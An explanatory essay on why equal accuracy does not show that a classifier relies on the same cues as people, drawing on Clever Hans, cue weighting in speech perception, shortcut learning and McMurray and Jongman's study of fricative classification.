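# Does matching human accuracy show that a model uses the same cues as people?

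## Cues, accuracy and reliance

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a recorded syllable, and returns a label for it. Researchers usually grade classifiers by the share of labels they get right, and often compare that share with the score of people who labelled the same inputs. Matching scores are not enough to show that the classifier uses the same features of the input as people do. That claim is about how the answers are produced, so it needs its own evidence. Animal psychologists encountered this problem more than a century ago.

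### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in Germany. People asked Hans to add numbers, read words or name the date, and he tapped out the answer with a hoof, usually correctly. An official commission found no trickery in September 1904. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the later experiments that explained the performance.

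Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numerals, and Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each test with the sum known to them both, he got 29 of 31.

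Hans was therefore getting something from the questioner, and Pfungst had to find out through which sense. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly. In von Osten's tests, nearly every answer was wrong when the horse's ears were muffled or the questioner's mouth was covered. When Pfungst repeated those tests, Hans kept answering correctly, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's result to autosuggestion. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could still see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans wore the blinders both times, so discomfort could not explain the drop.

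The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unknowingly jerked their head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

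Nobody could have learned this from the share of correct answers. At an ordinary performance, the horse could see the questioner, who knew the answer and whose head almost always jerked at the correct count. A horse that could add would have tapped the same numbers as one that watched heads and earned the same score, so more performances of this kind would not have distinguished them. Pfungst made progress by arranging situations in which the two would give different answers.

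### What a cue is

The head jerk was a cue. McMurray and Jongman (2011), in *What Information Is Necessary for Speech Categorization?*, define a cue as a measurable property of the speech signal that could help to identify something useful, such as which consonant a talker produced. They add that calling a property a cue does not imply that anyone uses it. The definition also applies to pictures, where an object's outline, colour and surface texture are all cues to what it is.

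The words "beer" and "pier" are the standard example in speech. To make either consonant, a talker closes the lips and releases them, and then the vocal folds start to vibrate. The delay between the release and the start of that vibration (voicing) is the voice onset time, or VOT. It is short for /b/ and longer for /p/. A second cue is the pitch of the voice as the vowel begins, measured as fundamental frequency, which tends to be lower after /b/ and higher after /p/. The two cues are redundant, meaning that they usually point to the same label. Francis, Kaganovich and Driscoll-Huber (2008), in *Cue-specific effects of categorization training on the relative weighting of acoustic cues*, note that each can signal the difference alone, and that listeners weight VOT more heavily when they have both. Yu (2022), in *Perceptual Cue Weighting Is Influenced by the Listener's Gender and Subjective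 Evaluations*, cites a count of as many as sixteen cues to this contrast in English.

Cue reliance is the degree to which a person's or a model's answers change when one cue changes and everything else stays fixed. A cue weight puts a number on it. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits the probability $p$ of answering "pier" as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_V V + b_F F$$

where $V$ is the voice onset time and $F$ the onset pitch. The weights are $b_V$ and $b_F$, and comparing them makes sense only if both cues are on a common scale.

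Hodson, Shinn-Cunningham and Holt (2023), in *Statistical learning across passive listening adjusts perceptual weights of speech input dimensions*, measured the pitch weight on its own. They edited recordings to fix VOT at 15 milliseconds, which favours neither "beer" nor "pier", and set the onset pitch to either 220 or 300 hertz. Before each test sound, listeners heard eight clear examples of the two words. When the examples followed the usual English pattern, the higher pitch raised the log-odds of "pier" by 2.38 in one experiment with 30 listeners, which multiplies the odds by about eleven. When the examples reversed the pattern, with high pitch on "beer" and low pitch on "pier", the effect for the same test sounds fell to 0.61, too small to distinguish from zero with that many listeners. How much people rely on a cue therefore depends on the setting as well as the listener, so a weight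 measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

People also differ in which cues they use, which the phrase "the cues that people use" obscures. Yu describes a study of native Korean speakers in which some listeners relied on voice onset time (VOT) regardless of pitch, others relied on pitch regardless of VOT, and others answered "voiceless" (the /p/ type) only when both cues indicated it. All of them would give the same answer for a syllable whose VOT and pitch agree.

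### Informative, represented, relied on

People make three different claims about cues, often in the same words:

- A cue is *informative* if it helps to predict the label in some set of data. Measuring the cue on labelled examples, and checking that a rule based on it beats guessing on fresh ones, would show this without any reference to a listener or a model.
- A cue is *represented* in a model if the model's internal activity carries its value. Recovering that value from the activity, usually by training a small classifier on it (probing), would show this.
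- A cue is *relied on* if it makes a difference to the answer. Changing the cue while holding everything else fixed, and seeing the answers change, would show this.

A cue can be perfectly informative without being used. In Pfungst's card tests with the horse Clever Hans, the printed numeral always gave the correct answer, but it had no effect on Hans. As far as Pfungst could tell, the horse never looked at the things he was supposed to read or count.

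A neural network can represent features that are irrelevant to its task, and can represent useful ones only weakly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave an untrained image network with random weights pictures of a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. A simple decoder could identify either letter from one of the network's layers with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After they trained networks to name one feature of a picture, features unrelated to the label could still be decoded above chance. But when two features each predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented one much less clearly than the other, and sometimes less clearly than the untrained network had.

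Information that can be decoded from a brain, as from a model, is not necessarily used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. To show that information is used, they recommend removing or changing it and checking whether later processing or behaviour changes as expected.

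The term "represented" needs some care, because what a researcher can recover from a model depends on the decoder. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally separates encoding from decodability. A representation $\phi(O)$ of an input $O$ encodes a quantity $M$ if their mutual information, $I(\phi(O);M)$, exceeds some positive threshold. Decodability also depends on the family of decoders and the error tolerated. Suppose a layer stores only $M^2$, where $M$ can be positive or negative. The layer carries information about $M$, but a linear decoder computes $aM^2 + b$, which is the same for $M$ and $-M$, so it cannot recover $M$. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. The paper treats use as a property of the whole classifier and the answers it gives, so decoding alone cannot show whether the classifier uses $M$.

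### Scores and test items

Accuracy is the share of items that an observer labels correctly. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce. With $k$ equally common labels it is $1/k$, which is 50% for "beer" against "pier" and 4.3% for the 23 letters in Hermann and Lampinen's task. A score is at ceiling when it is too close to 100% to show a real difference between two observers. Human-level accuracy means the same accuracy as a stated group of people on the same items, so the level depends on which people and which items are chosen.

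A confusion matrix keeps more of the data than accuracy does. It is a table that counts, for each correct label, how often the observer gave each possible answer. Murphy, Nozari and Holt (2025), in *Bears don’t always mess with beers*, included some unmistakable syllables to check that their listeners were paying attention, and the results fill a small one:

| Syllable played | Heard as /b/ | Heard as /p/ |
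|---|---|---|
| Short VOT, low pitch | 93% | 7% |
| Long VOT, high pitch | 4% | 96% |

These listeners could clearly tell the consonants apart. The table doesn't show how they did it, because VOT and pitch indicated the same consonant on every syllable. A listener who used only pitch could have produced the same numbers.

Murphy and colleagues tested reliance on pitch with controlled stimuli, which are inputs made or edited so that one cue varies while the others stay fixed. Their stimuli had a VOT of 25 milliseconds, which was ambiguous for these recordings, and an onset pitch of either 230 or 310 hertz. A cue conflict is a stimulus in which two cues point to different labels, such as a syllable with a short VOT and a high pitch. Pfungst's 3 plus 4 problem was also a cue conflict, because the sum pointed to 7 and the head movement pointed to 14.

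Cue suppression means removing or degrading one cue and measuring how much accuracy falls. Pfungst did this properly when he fitted the horse Hans with large blinders, but a weaker version lets some of the cue through. Von Osten had first insisted on smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests with those, Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans was right in 72% of the doubtful tests. Counting them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, makes it seem that Hans answered correctly about half the time without seeing anyone, and falsely suggests that he did not need to see people. Redundant cues cause a different problem, because accuracy may hardly fall if an observer who normally relies on the missing cue can use another.

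A shortcut is an unintended cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. People shown such pictures typically go by shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and no test with the original layout could have shown which of the three cues the network used. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended cue, and networks often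 learn whichever predictive cue is easiest to extract.

### Two directions of inference

Comparisons between models and people support two quite different arguments, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One approach uses a model with known cues to draw conclusions about people. A researcher measures a list of cues, gives a classifier only those measurements, and compares its accuracy with that of listeners, as McMurray and Jongman did for fricatives (consonants such as /f/ and /s/). The researcher knows what information the classifier had, but not what the listeners used. If the classifier is much less accurate than the listeners, then those cues, combined in that way, cannot account for human performance. If it matches them, the cues are sufficient for the task, but listeners might still be using others that carry the same information. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that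 mechanisms found inside trained models can suggest hypotheses about the world outside the model, but that confirming those hypotheses takes independent evidence.

The other argument wrongly infers a model's unknown cues from the cues people use. The reasoning is that because people recognise objects by shape, a network that recognises objects as accurately must also use shape. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "same strategy assumption" and trace it to research on animals. They describe rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. They heard this story by personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than Pfungst's tables, but the mistake has the same form.

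This second argument also depends on the premise, often unchecked, that people rely on the cue in question for the items in the test. High accuracy doesn't establish this for people any more than it does for a network. The split between listeners who used VOT and those who used pitch is a reason to measure people's reliance on the cue.

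## What equal accuracy can and cannot show

Two observers can rely on different cues and still get the same score, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a test contains items from two equally common classes, A and B, and every item carries two cues. Each cue points to the right class on 90% of items. The cues are independent given the class, which means that within each class, cue 1 is wrong equally often whether cue 2 is right or wrong.

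### Three observers with one score

The cue-1 observer always gives the answer that cue 1 points to, and the cue-2 observer always follows cue 2. The two-cue observer gives the cues' shared answer when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree.

| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Share of items | Cue-1 observer | Cue-2 observer | Two-cue observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81% | Right | Right | Right |
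| Right | Wrong | 9% | Right | Wrong | Right half the time |
| Wrong | Right | 9% | Wrong | Right | Right half the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |

The two-cue observer's score is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, so adding a second cue of the same quality doesn't improve accuracy. When the cues agree, their shared answer is right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82), but when they disagree, both answers are equally likely and no rule can do better than guessing. A third independent cue with the same reliability would break these ties, and a majority vote would then score 97.2%. A less reliable second cue wouldn't help either. If cue 2 were right on only 80% of items, the best rule would be to follow cue 1 whenever they disagreed, which again gives 90%.

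The cue-1 and cue-2 observers give opposite answers on 18% of the items. They make the same mistake on only 1%, as often as expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of zero, as a later section explains). Their accuracy scores don't show any of this, but items with conflicting cues make the difference obvious. When cue 1 points to A and cue 2 points to B, the cue-1 observer always answers A, the cue-2 observer always answers B, and the two-cue observer gives each answer half the time.

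Cue suppression works less well here because it may not distinguish the cue-2 observer from the two-cue observer. Without cue 1, the cue-1 observer's accuracy falls to 50%. The cue-2 observer stays at 90%, and so does the two-cue observer if it can fall back on cue 2.

### What a match is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the problem. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a model uses the same cues as people, $D$ the hypothesis that it uses different ones, and $M$ the observation that their scores match within some margin. Then

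$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(D \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid D)}$$

The match can change a researcher's odds only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Suppose that people follow cue 1 and a model follows either cue 1 or cue 2. Both kinds of model have the same chance of matching the human score, so the ratio is 1. The match therefore leaves the researcher's odds unchanged, even if the test has a million items.

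Suppose instead that the only rival is a cue with 80% reliability. People score 90%, the test has 1,000 items, and a match means a score within two percentage points. A model that follows the 90% cue will match more than 95% of the time, and a model that follows the 80% cue will almost never match, so a match is close to conclusive evidence that the model follows the 90% cue. The model and human scores are the same as in the previous case. Only the score that the rival cue would have produced is different, and the researcher can't determine that from either the model's score or the human score.

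Usually there are several rivals, and $P(M \mid D)$ is an average over them:

$$P(M \mid D) = \sum_k P(D_k \mid D)\, P(M \mid D_k)$$

where $D_k$ is the hypothesis that the model uses the $k$-th alternative set of cues. If one rival is the 80% cue, the other is a redundant cue with 90% reliability, and they are equally plausible, the ratio is about 2. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of shared cues at about two thirds. All of the remaining doubt concerns the redundant cue, and testing on more items of the same kind won't reduce it.

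Scores near ceiling also hide differences between cues. On 200 items, an observer using a cue that is right 99.5% of the time makes one error on average, and an observer using a cue that is right 99% of the time makes two. A test of that size is too small to show that the cues differ in reliability.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the model reached its score. Training adjusts a network to raise its accuracy, using whatever cues help. If developers keep improving a system until it reaches the human score, or publish the version that does, a match was likely under either hypothesis and the ratio moves towards 1. A match is better evidence when nobody was aiming for it, for example when a model trained on ordinary recordings scores the same as listeners on distorted ones.

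### Where accuracy does limit the cues

In some circumstances a score can rule cues in or out. The most useful argument of this kind starts from the best accuracy that a set of cues $C$ allows. For each combination of cue values $c$, let $P(y \mid c)$ be the share of test items with those values that belong to class $y$. The best possible answer is the most common class, so the best possible accuracy is

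$$A^*(C) = \sum_c P(c)\, \max_y P(y \mid c)$$

No observer whose answers depend only on $C$ can beat $A^*(C)$ on average, because for each combination of cue values, no answer is right more often than the most common class. If people reliably score above $A^*(C)$ on the same items, they must be using something outside $C$. In the two-cue example, $A^*$ is 90%, so people who scored 96% on a long test would have to be using something besides those two cues.

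The "something more" could be a third cue, or a finer measurement of a cue already on the list, such as a duration in milliseconds where the researcher recorded only "short" or "long". It could also be context that lets a listener interpret a cue relative to the talker, or memory of earlier items in the test. The argument shows that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

The argument works only with the best classifier, because a weaker one can fail even when the cues are sufficient. Suppose each cue is either high or low, all four combinations are equally common, and an item belongs to class A if the cues match and class B if they differ. Neither cue alone predicts the class. A logistic regression with one weight per cue, like the one for "beer" and "pier", would do no better than guessing, but a classifier that checks whether the cues match would always be right. If people scored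 100%, a researcher who had tried only the regression would wrongly conclude that they were using an extra cue.

Researchers can rarely calculate $A^*$, because they don't know the true probabilities. Instead they train a classifier, and its accuracy on new items from the test population estimates a lower bound on $A^*$. The case for a missing cue is therefore stronger when several flexible kinds of classifier, each trained on plenty of data, all level off below the human score. McMurray and Jongman use this argument when they compare classifiers with listeners, as the next section describes.

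If an observer still does well on items that lack a cue, its accuracy also shows that it doesn't need the cue for those items. It may still use the cue when it is present, as the two-cue observer shows. The cue also has to be completely absent, and von Osten's smaller blinders did not ensure that.

We can use a score to tell which cue is being used if each possible cue predicts a different score. In Pfungst's test with whispered sums, a horse that could add would have got most of them right, while a horse that watched people's heads would have got almost none.

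This kind of selection can give the wrong answer if the list of candidates is incomplete or the assumptions about how an observer uses each cue are wrong. Suppose the candidates are three single cues with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, and an observer scores 80%. The observer could be following the 80% cue, or following the 90% cue and guessing on a quarter of the items (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80).

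### Do hard tasks force the same solution?

The examples so far have assumed that rival cues exist. On a very difficult task there may be few or none, and this is the best reason to trust a match. Engineers struggled for decades to build systems that could recognise speech from many talkers in noisy rooms, or objects from any angle. If very few strategies work, two systems that both succeed have probably found the same one. In the terms used above, $P(M \mid D)$ is low because almost no other strategy would have worked.

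Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, start from a version of this idea. They accept that artificial and biological hearing could solve the same problem in different ways, but suggest that the constraints of the task can lead them to similar solutions. Redundancy in the input can let those solutions diverge, whereas systems tend to use the same cue when nothing else in the signal would work. Their experiments with altered speech, covered in a later section, test how far the convergence goes.

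*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. It builds on an informal principle from Cao and Yamins that the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. Yamins and Nayebi want to explain why, across many networks, those that perform better on tasks such as recognising objects or words also tend to have internal activity that better predicts brain recordings.

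Their theorems compare the internal layers of two networks. Two layers are *weakly aligned* if one fixed linear map (plus a constant) converts the activity of one into the activity of the other on every input in the task. They are *strongly aligned* if the individual units match one to one, apart from a possible rescaling. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the relevant units make a real difference to the next layer, then the share of units that match in the earlier layer is at least

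$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that any network of that design must use there to solve the task. Yamins and Nayebi treat $m$ as a measure of difficulty. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80% must have counterparts in the other network. A further theorem covers networks that are *minimal*, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, the alignment spreads back through the earlier layers, except for a set of parameter settings so thin that a random draw would never land in it.

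Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task. They leave open whether real networks and brains are close to minimal, and whether training might steer networks towards the exceptional settings. They cite some encouraging evidence from other researchers, including a finding that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks developed more similar dynamics from different starting points, even as their weights became less similar.

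The theorems, though, show less about cues than they first appear to. They require the final layers to correspond on every input, whereas the cue-1 and cue-2 observers have identical scores but disagree on 18% of items. Alignment also cannot distinguish between two cues that agree on every input in the task. If a unit in one network responds to cue 1 and a unit in the other responds to cue 2, the units have identical activity on those inputs and count as aligned, but they will respond differently to the first picture or sound in which the cues differ. The network that sorted stars from moons by their position had this problem.

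Whether a harder task removes rival strategies depends on how it is made harder. Variety that breaks the link between cues, such as stars in all four corners, removes them. Adding classes or noise can make a task harder but leave two redundant cues as redundant as before. Speech therefore seems a poor candidate for convergence on a single cue, since up to sixteen cues to the difference between /b/ and /p/ have been counted.

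### Equally accurate models that differ

Machine learning researchers can test convergence by training the same network several times. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. They found that such models can behave differently on stress tests, which change the conditions or probe particular kinds of input. This happened even when the models differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the initial weights. The training data, the network design and the difficulty of the task therefore didn't determine how a model would behave elsewhere.

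In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined whether models with similar accuracy depend on the same input features. One of their tasks was to identify spoken letter names from 617 acoustic features. They trained pools of 100 small networks, varying the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or the pattern of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Average accuracy was about 86% in every pool. Within each pool, they kept the models whose accuracy was close to the best and compared pairs that gave the same answer to the same recording. They used attribution methods to score each feature's influence on the answer, then measured how many top-scoring features the two models shared. Models with similar accuracy often had different top features. On the letters and the two other non-photographic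 tasks, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap.

This suggests different cues, but attribution scores have problems, and Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two models use different mechanisms. A defender of convergence could also object that these networks were far from meeting the conditions of the theorems. They got about one letter in seven wrong, and dropout probably encourages redundant units, since the network has to work with half of them off.

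The stress tests are harder to dismiss, because they measure behaviour. They are also compatible with the theorems, which only describe activity on the task's inputs. Cue reliance also depends on what happens when conditions change, so the stress tests are more direct evidence of it. When a task is hard and its inputs are varied, convergence is still a fair reason to consider shared cues more likely at the outset, but a test that separates the cues is still needed.

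Such a test can be very small. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can distinguish two candidates that agree on the observed data. For the cue-1 and cue-2 observers, one item on which the cues conflict is enough. But the result applies only to the model tested. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models, and another training run could produce a model that works differently inside.

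### When a lower score misleads

A difference in accuracy does not show that a model and people use different cues, whichever scores higher. The observer who follows the 90% cue but guesses on a quarter of the items relies on the same cue as an attentive observer and scores ten points lower.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Someone who knows how to conjugate "swim" can still say "I swimmed yesterday". Firestone notes that critics of accuracy benchmarks have long recognised that people and machines can perform alike for different reasons. He is concerned with the less familiar case in which they perform differently despite similar competence.

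His examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this could just reflect poor motor control. When psychologists had them watch puppet shows, which requires no motor control, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. Removing a physical limitation can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This makes it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity itself.

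People and image classifiers also work under different constraints. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, but a network may receive a picture equally sharp everywhere. A network usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that a picture looks like nothing in particular. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each so that it measures the same ability in both.

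A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can confidently call a meaningless pattern an "armadillo", which is a well-known kind of failure. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people had to label such patterns from a preset list and could predict the network's choices with high accuracy. This doesn't establish that people and the network process the pictures alike, because guessing what a machine would answer is different from seeing an armadillo. But it suggests that people can see some of the cues behind the network's answers, and that part of the apparent difference between them came from the response options each had.

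Comparisons can also go wrong by overestimating people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of machines often do this, a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*. For instance, critics complain that networks need far more examples than people do. In an earlier draft, Buckner argues that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which people would normally count as one example, might fairly count as tens of thousands, because the infant sees the toy from many angles and the brain replays the experience later. The same bias can affect claims about cues, for example when a critic faults a network for ignoring shape without checking that people use shape on the same pictures.

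Even the human score may be unreliable. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) report in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that some published comparisons omitted basic facts about the people tested, such as how many there were or how much they varied. One claim that a classifier had beaten humans at labelling images was based on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues recommend designing the test around the differences between people and algorithms, and matching the items and their difficulty. They also recommend following normal practice in psychology, including running a pilot and reporting how much participants agree.

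They also describe how the set-up can affect human scores in both directions. Fatigue, distraction and demands on memory lower scores, while outside knowledge raises them, as when a driver expects pedestrians near a crossing because of the street signs. In the exclusion argument, fatigue can hide the need for an extra cue but can't create a false need for one, because tired listeners score below their real ability. Outside knowledge can create a false need, because it can lift people above the best classifier that uses the listed cues even when they use no extra cue in the sound or picture under study.

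Group averages can hide differences in the cues that individual people use. Suppose that half of a group follows cue 1, the other half follows cue 2, and their average accuracy is 90%. On items where the cues conflict, the group splits evenly between the two answers. A model that weighed both cues and chose at random when they conflicted would match the group's accuracy and its average answer to every type of item, without resembling anyone in the group. Detecting this difference would require each person's answers to individual items.

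## Giving a classifier different cues and comparing it with listeners

McMurray and Jongman gave a classifier different sets of cues and compared each version with people who heard the same recordings. They used all eight English fricatives, the consonants at the start of "fat", "van", "think", "this", "sick", "zip", "ship" and "genre". Talkers make these hissing sounds by forcing air through a narrow gap in the mouth. Listeners mislabel some fricatives even in clear recordings, so a model can be compared with them on its pattern of mistakes as well as its accuracy.

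### The recordings and the listeners

Twenty talkers, ten women and ten men, said each fricative three times before each of six vowels, for a total of 2,880 recordings. McMurray and Jongman measured 24 cues in each recording. Ten describe the hiss, such as its duration, its loudness and the frequency at which it is strongest. The other fourteen come from the vowel or the transition into it, such as the pitch at the vowel's onset. As far as they knew, the list included every simple cue that anyone had proposed for these consonants, along with some new ones.

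All 24 cues carried some information about the fricative, but all also varied with the talker or the vowel, and some varied far more with these than with the fricative. Differences between talkers accounted for 84% of the variance in onset pitch, and differences between fricatives for about 2%. McMurray and Jongman looked for a cue that depended strongly on one property of the consonant and only slightly on its context, but found none.

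The listening test used 240 of the recordings, covering ten talkers and three vowels. Forty students at Cornell University labelled each recording twice, by circling one of the eight fricatives or "other". Twenty students heard whole syllables and scored 91.2%. The other twenty heard the hiss alone, with the vowel cut off, and scored 76.3%.

Some talkers were easier to understand than others in both conditions. With whole syllables, listeners did best before /u/ (as in "shoe") and worst before /i/ (as in "she"). With the hiss alone, the vowel that had originally followed made no reliable difference.

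### The classifier

The model was a logistic regression like the one for "beer" and "pier", extended to eight answers. For a recording with cue values $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, it computes a score for each fricative $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_c = b_{c0} + \sum_k b_{ck}\,x_k \qquad\qquad P(c) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

One fricative is the reference, with its score fixed at zero. The other seven each have a constant and one weight per cue, so a model with 24 cues has 7 × 24 = 168 weights and seven constants.

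McMurray and Jongman trained the model on the 2,640 recordings that the listeners did not hear. They trained it to predict the fricative that the talker had intended, without using any of the listeners' answers. A model fitted to those answers might reproduce listeners' mistakes just because its cue weights were adjusted to match them. That could not happen here, so if the model makes the same mistakes as listeners, the resemblance has to come from the information in the cues and the way the model combines them.

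The model returns eight probabilities, while a listener gives one answer, so McMurray and Jongman scored the model in two ways. Under the best-guess rule, the model always gives the most probable answer. Under the probabilistic rule, it gives each answer at a rate equal to its probability. If the model assigns 0.6 to /f/ and 0.4 to /v/, the best-guess rule always returns /f/, and the probabilistic rule returns /f/ six times in ten. Listeners who heard the same whole syllable twice gave the same answer 90.5% of the time. They were less consistent than the best-guess rule but more consistent than the probabilistic rule would be on an uncertain item, so McMurray and Jongman treated the two scores as the ends of a range.

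### Compensation

The comparison used three versions of the input. The first had 13 raw cues. Nine of these were the cues that depended least on talker and vowel, and the other four helped to separate /f/ and /v/ from the two "th" sounds, which the nine did poorly. The second version had all 24 raw cues. The third had all 24 cues after compensation, which means interpreting a cue relative to its context.

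Their example of compensation uses the pitch at the start of the vowel. In these recordings it averaged 149 hertz after voiced fricatives such as /z/ and 163 hertz after voiceless ones such as /s/, but it varied so much that the two groups overlapped almost completely. A pitch of 154 hertz could be a little high for a voiced sound or a little low for a voiceless one. Suppose the listener recognises the talker, whose pitch averages 128 hertz. The vowel began 26 hertz above that average, so the fricative was probably voiceless.

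McMurray and Jongman call their version of this "computing cues relative to expectations". For each cue, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the cue's value from the talker and the vowel, then replaced the measured value with its distance from the prediction:

$$x_k' = \frac{x_k - \hat{x}_k(t,v)}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\hat{x}_k(t,v)$ is the value expected for talker $t$ and vowel $v$, and $\sigma_k$ is the typical size of the prediction error. These regressions contain no information about which fricative the talker said, so the new values could have made fricatives harder to classify rather than easier.

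### Accuracy and the pattern of errors

The listeners' score with whole syllables was 91.2%. The models scored as follows on the same recordings:

| Cues given to the model | Best-guess rule | Probabilistic rule | Correlation with listeners' accuracy across talkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 raw cues | 83.3% | 74.5% | 0.18 |
| 24 raw cues | 85.0% | 79.2% | −0.01 |
| 24 compensated cues | 92.9% | 87.0% | 0.52 |

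Only the compensated model's range includes the listeners' score. Adding 11 raw cues to the original 13 raised the best-guess score by less than two points, while compensating all 24 raised it by almost eight.

McMurray and Jongman also checked which recordings each model classified less accurately. In both raw-cue models, the vowel had the opposite effect on accuracy from the one it had for listeners. The 24-cue model, for example, was most accurate before /i/, where listeners were least accurate. The compensated model showed the same vowel pattern as listeners, and it was the only model whose accuracy varied noticeably with theirs from talker to talker.

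Surprisingly, the model's accuracy depended on talker and vowel in the way that listeners' did only after compensation had removed the average effects of both from every cue. McMurray and Jongman suggest that some contexts benefit more from compensation than others. Talkers round their lips to say /u/, and they start during the preceding consonant, which changes its hiss. A listener who can tell that the vowel is /u/ can allow for this change, which would explain why people did best before that vowel.

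Each error pattern is limited evidence on its own. With only ten talkers, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of at least 0.52, positive or negative, about one time in eight. Three vowels can be ranked in only six ways, so a match there could also be luck. The combined evidence is stronger because accuracy and both error patterns favoured the same model, and nobody had fitted it to any of them.

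The study provides less evidence about which cues listeners use. When McMurray and Jongman tested what each cue contributed, the model with 24 raw cues made no significant use of five of them, including the second formant (a resonance of the vocal tract), which many earlier studies had treated as important. After compensation, all 24 contributed. But these results describe the recordings rather than the listeners, because the model learned its weights from the sounds talkers intended to make. McMurray and Jongman conclude that the exact choice of cues matters less once a model has many redundant cues and interprets them in context.

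### The hiss alone

Their other listening condition shows what happens when accuracy is the only evidence on the question. For the hiss alone, they removed the cues that depend on the vowel and trained new models on the rest, which were nine of the 13 cues in one set and ten of the 24 in the other.

| Cues given to the model | Best-guess rule | Probabilistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 raw cues from the hiss | 78.8% | 70.1% |
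| 10 raw cues from the hiss | 79.2% | 69.7% |

Listeners scored 76.3%, which falls inside both ranges. The extra cue in the larger set is kurtosis, a measure of how sharply peaked the spectrum of the hiss is, and these scores don't show whether listeners use it. Similar scores would be likely anyway, because the two sets share nine cues. But the ranges are about nine points wide, so quite different sets of cues could also produce scores within them.

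The ten-cue model also reproduced the listeners' relative accuracy on seven of the eight fricatives. It was too accurate only on the "th" of "this", perhaps for reasons that have little to do with hearing. Listeners may have been reluctant to choose this sound as an answer because English uses it at the start of a few grammatical words, such as "the" and "that", and spells it like the "th" of "think". However, the model did not match how listeners' accuracy varied from talker to talker (the correlation was −0.04).

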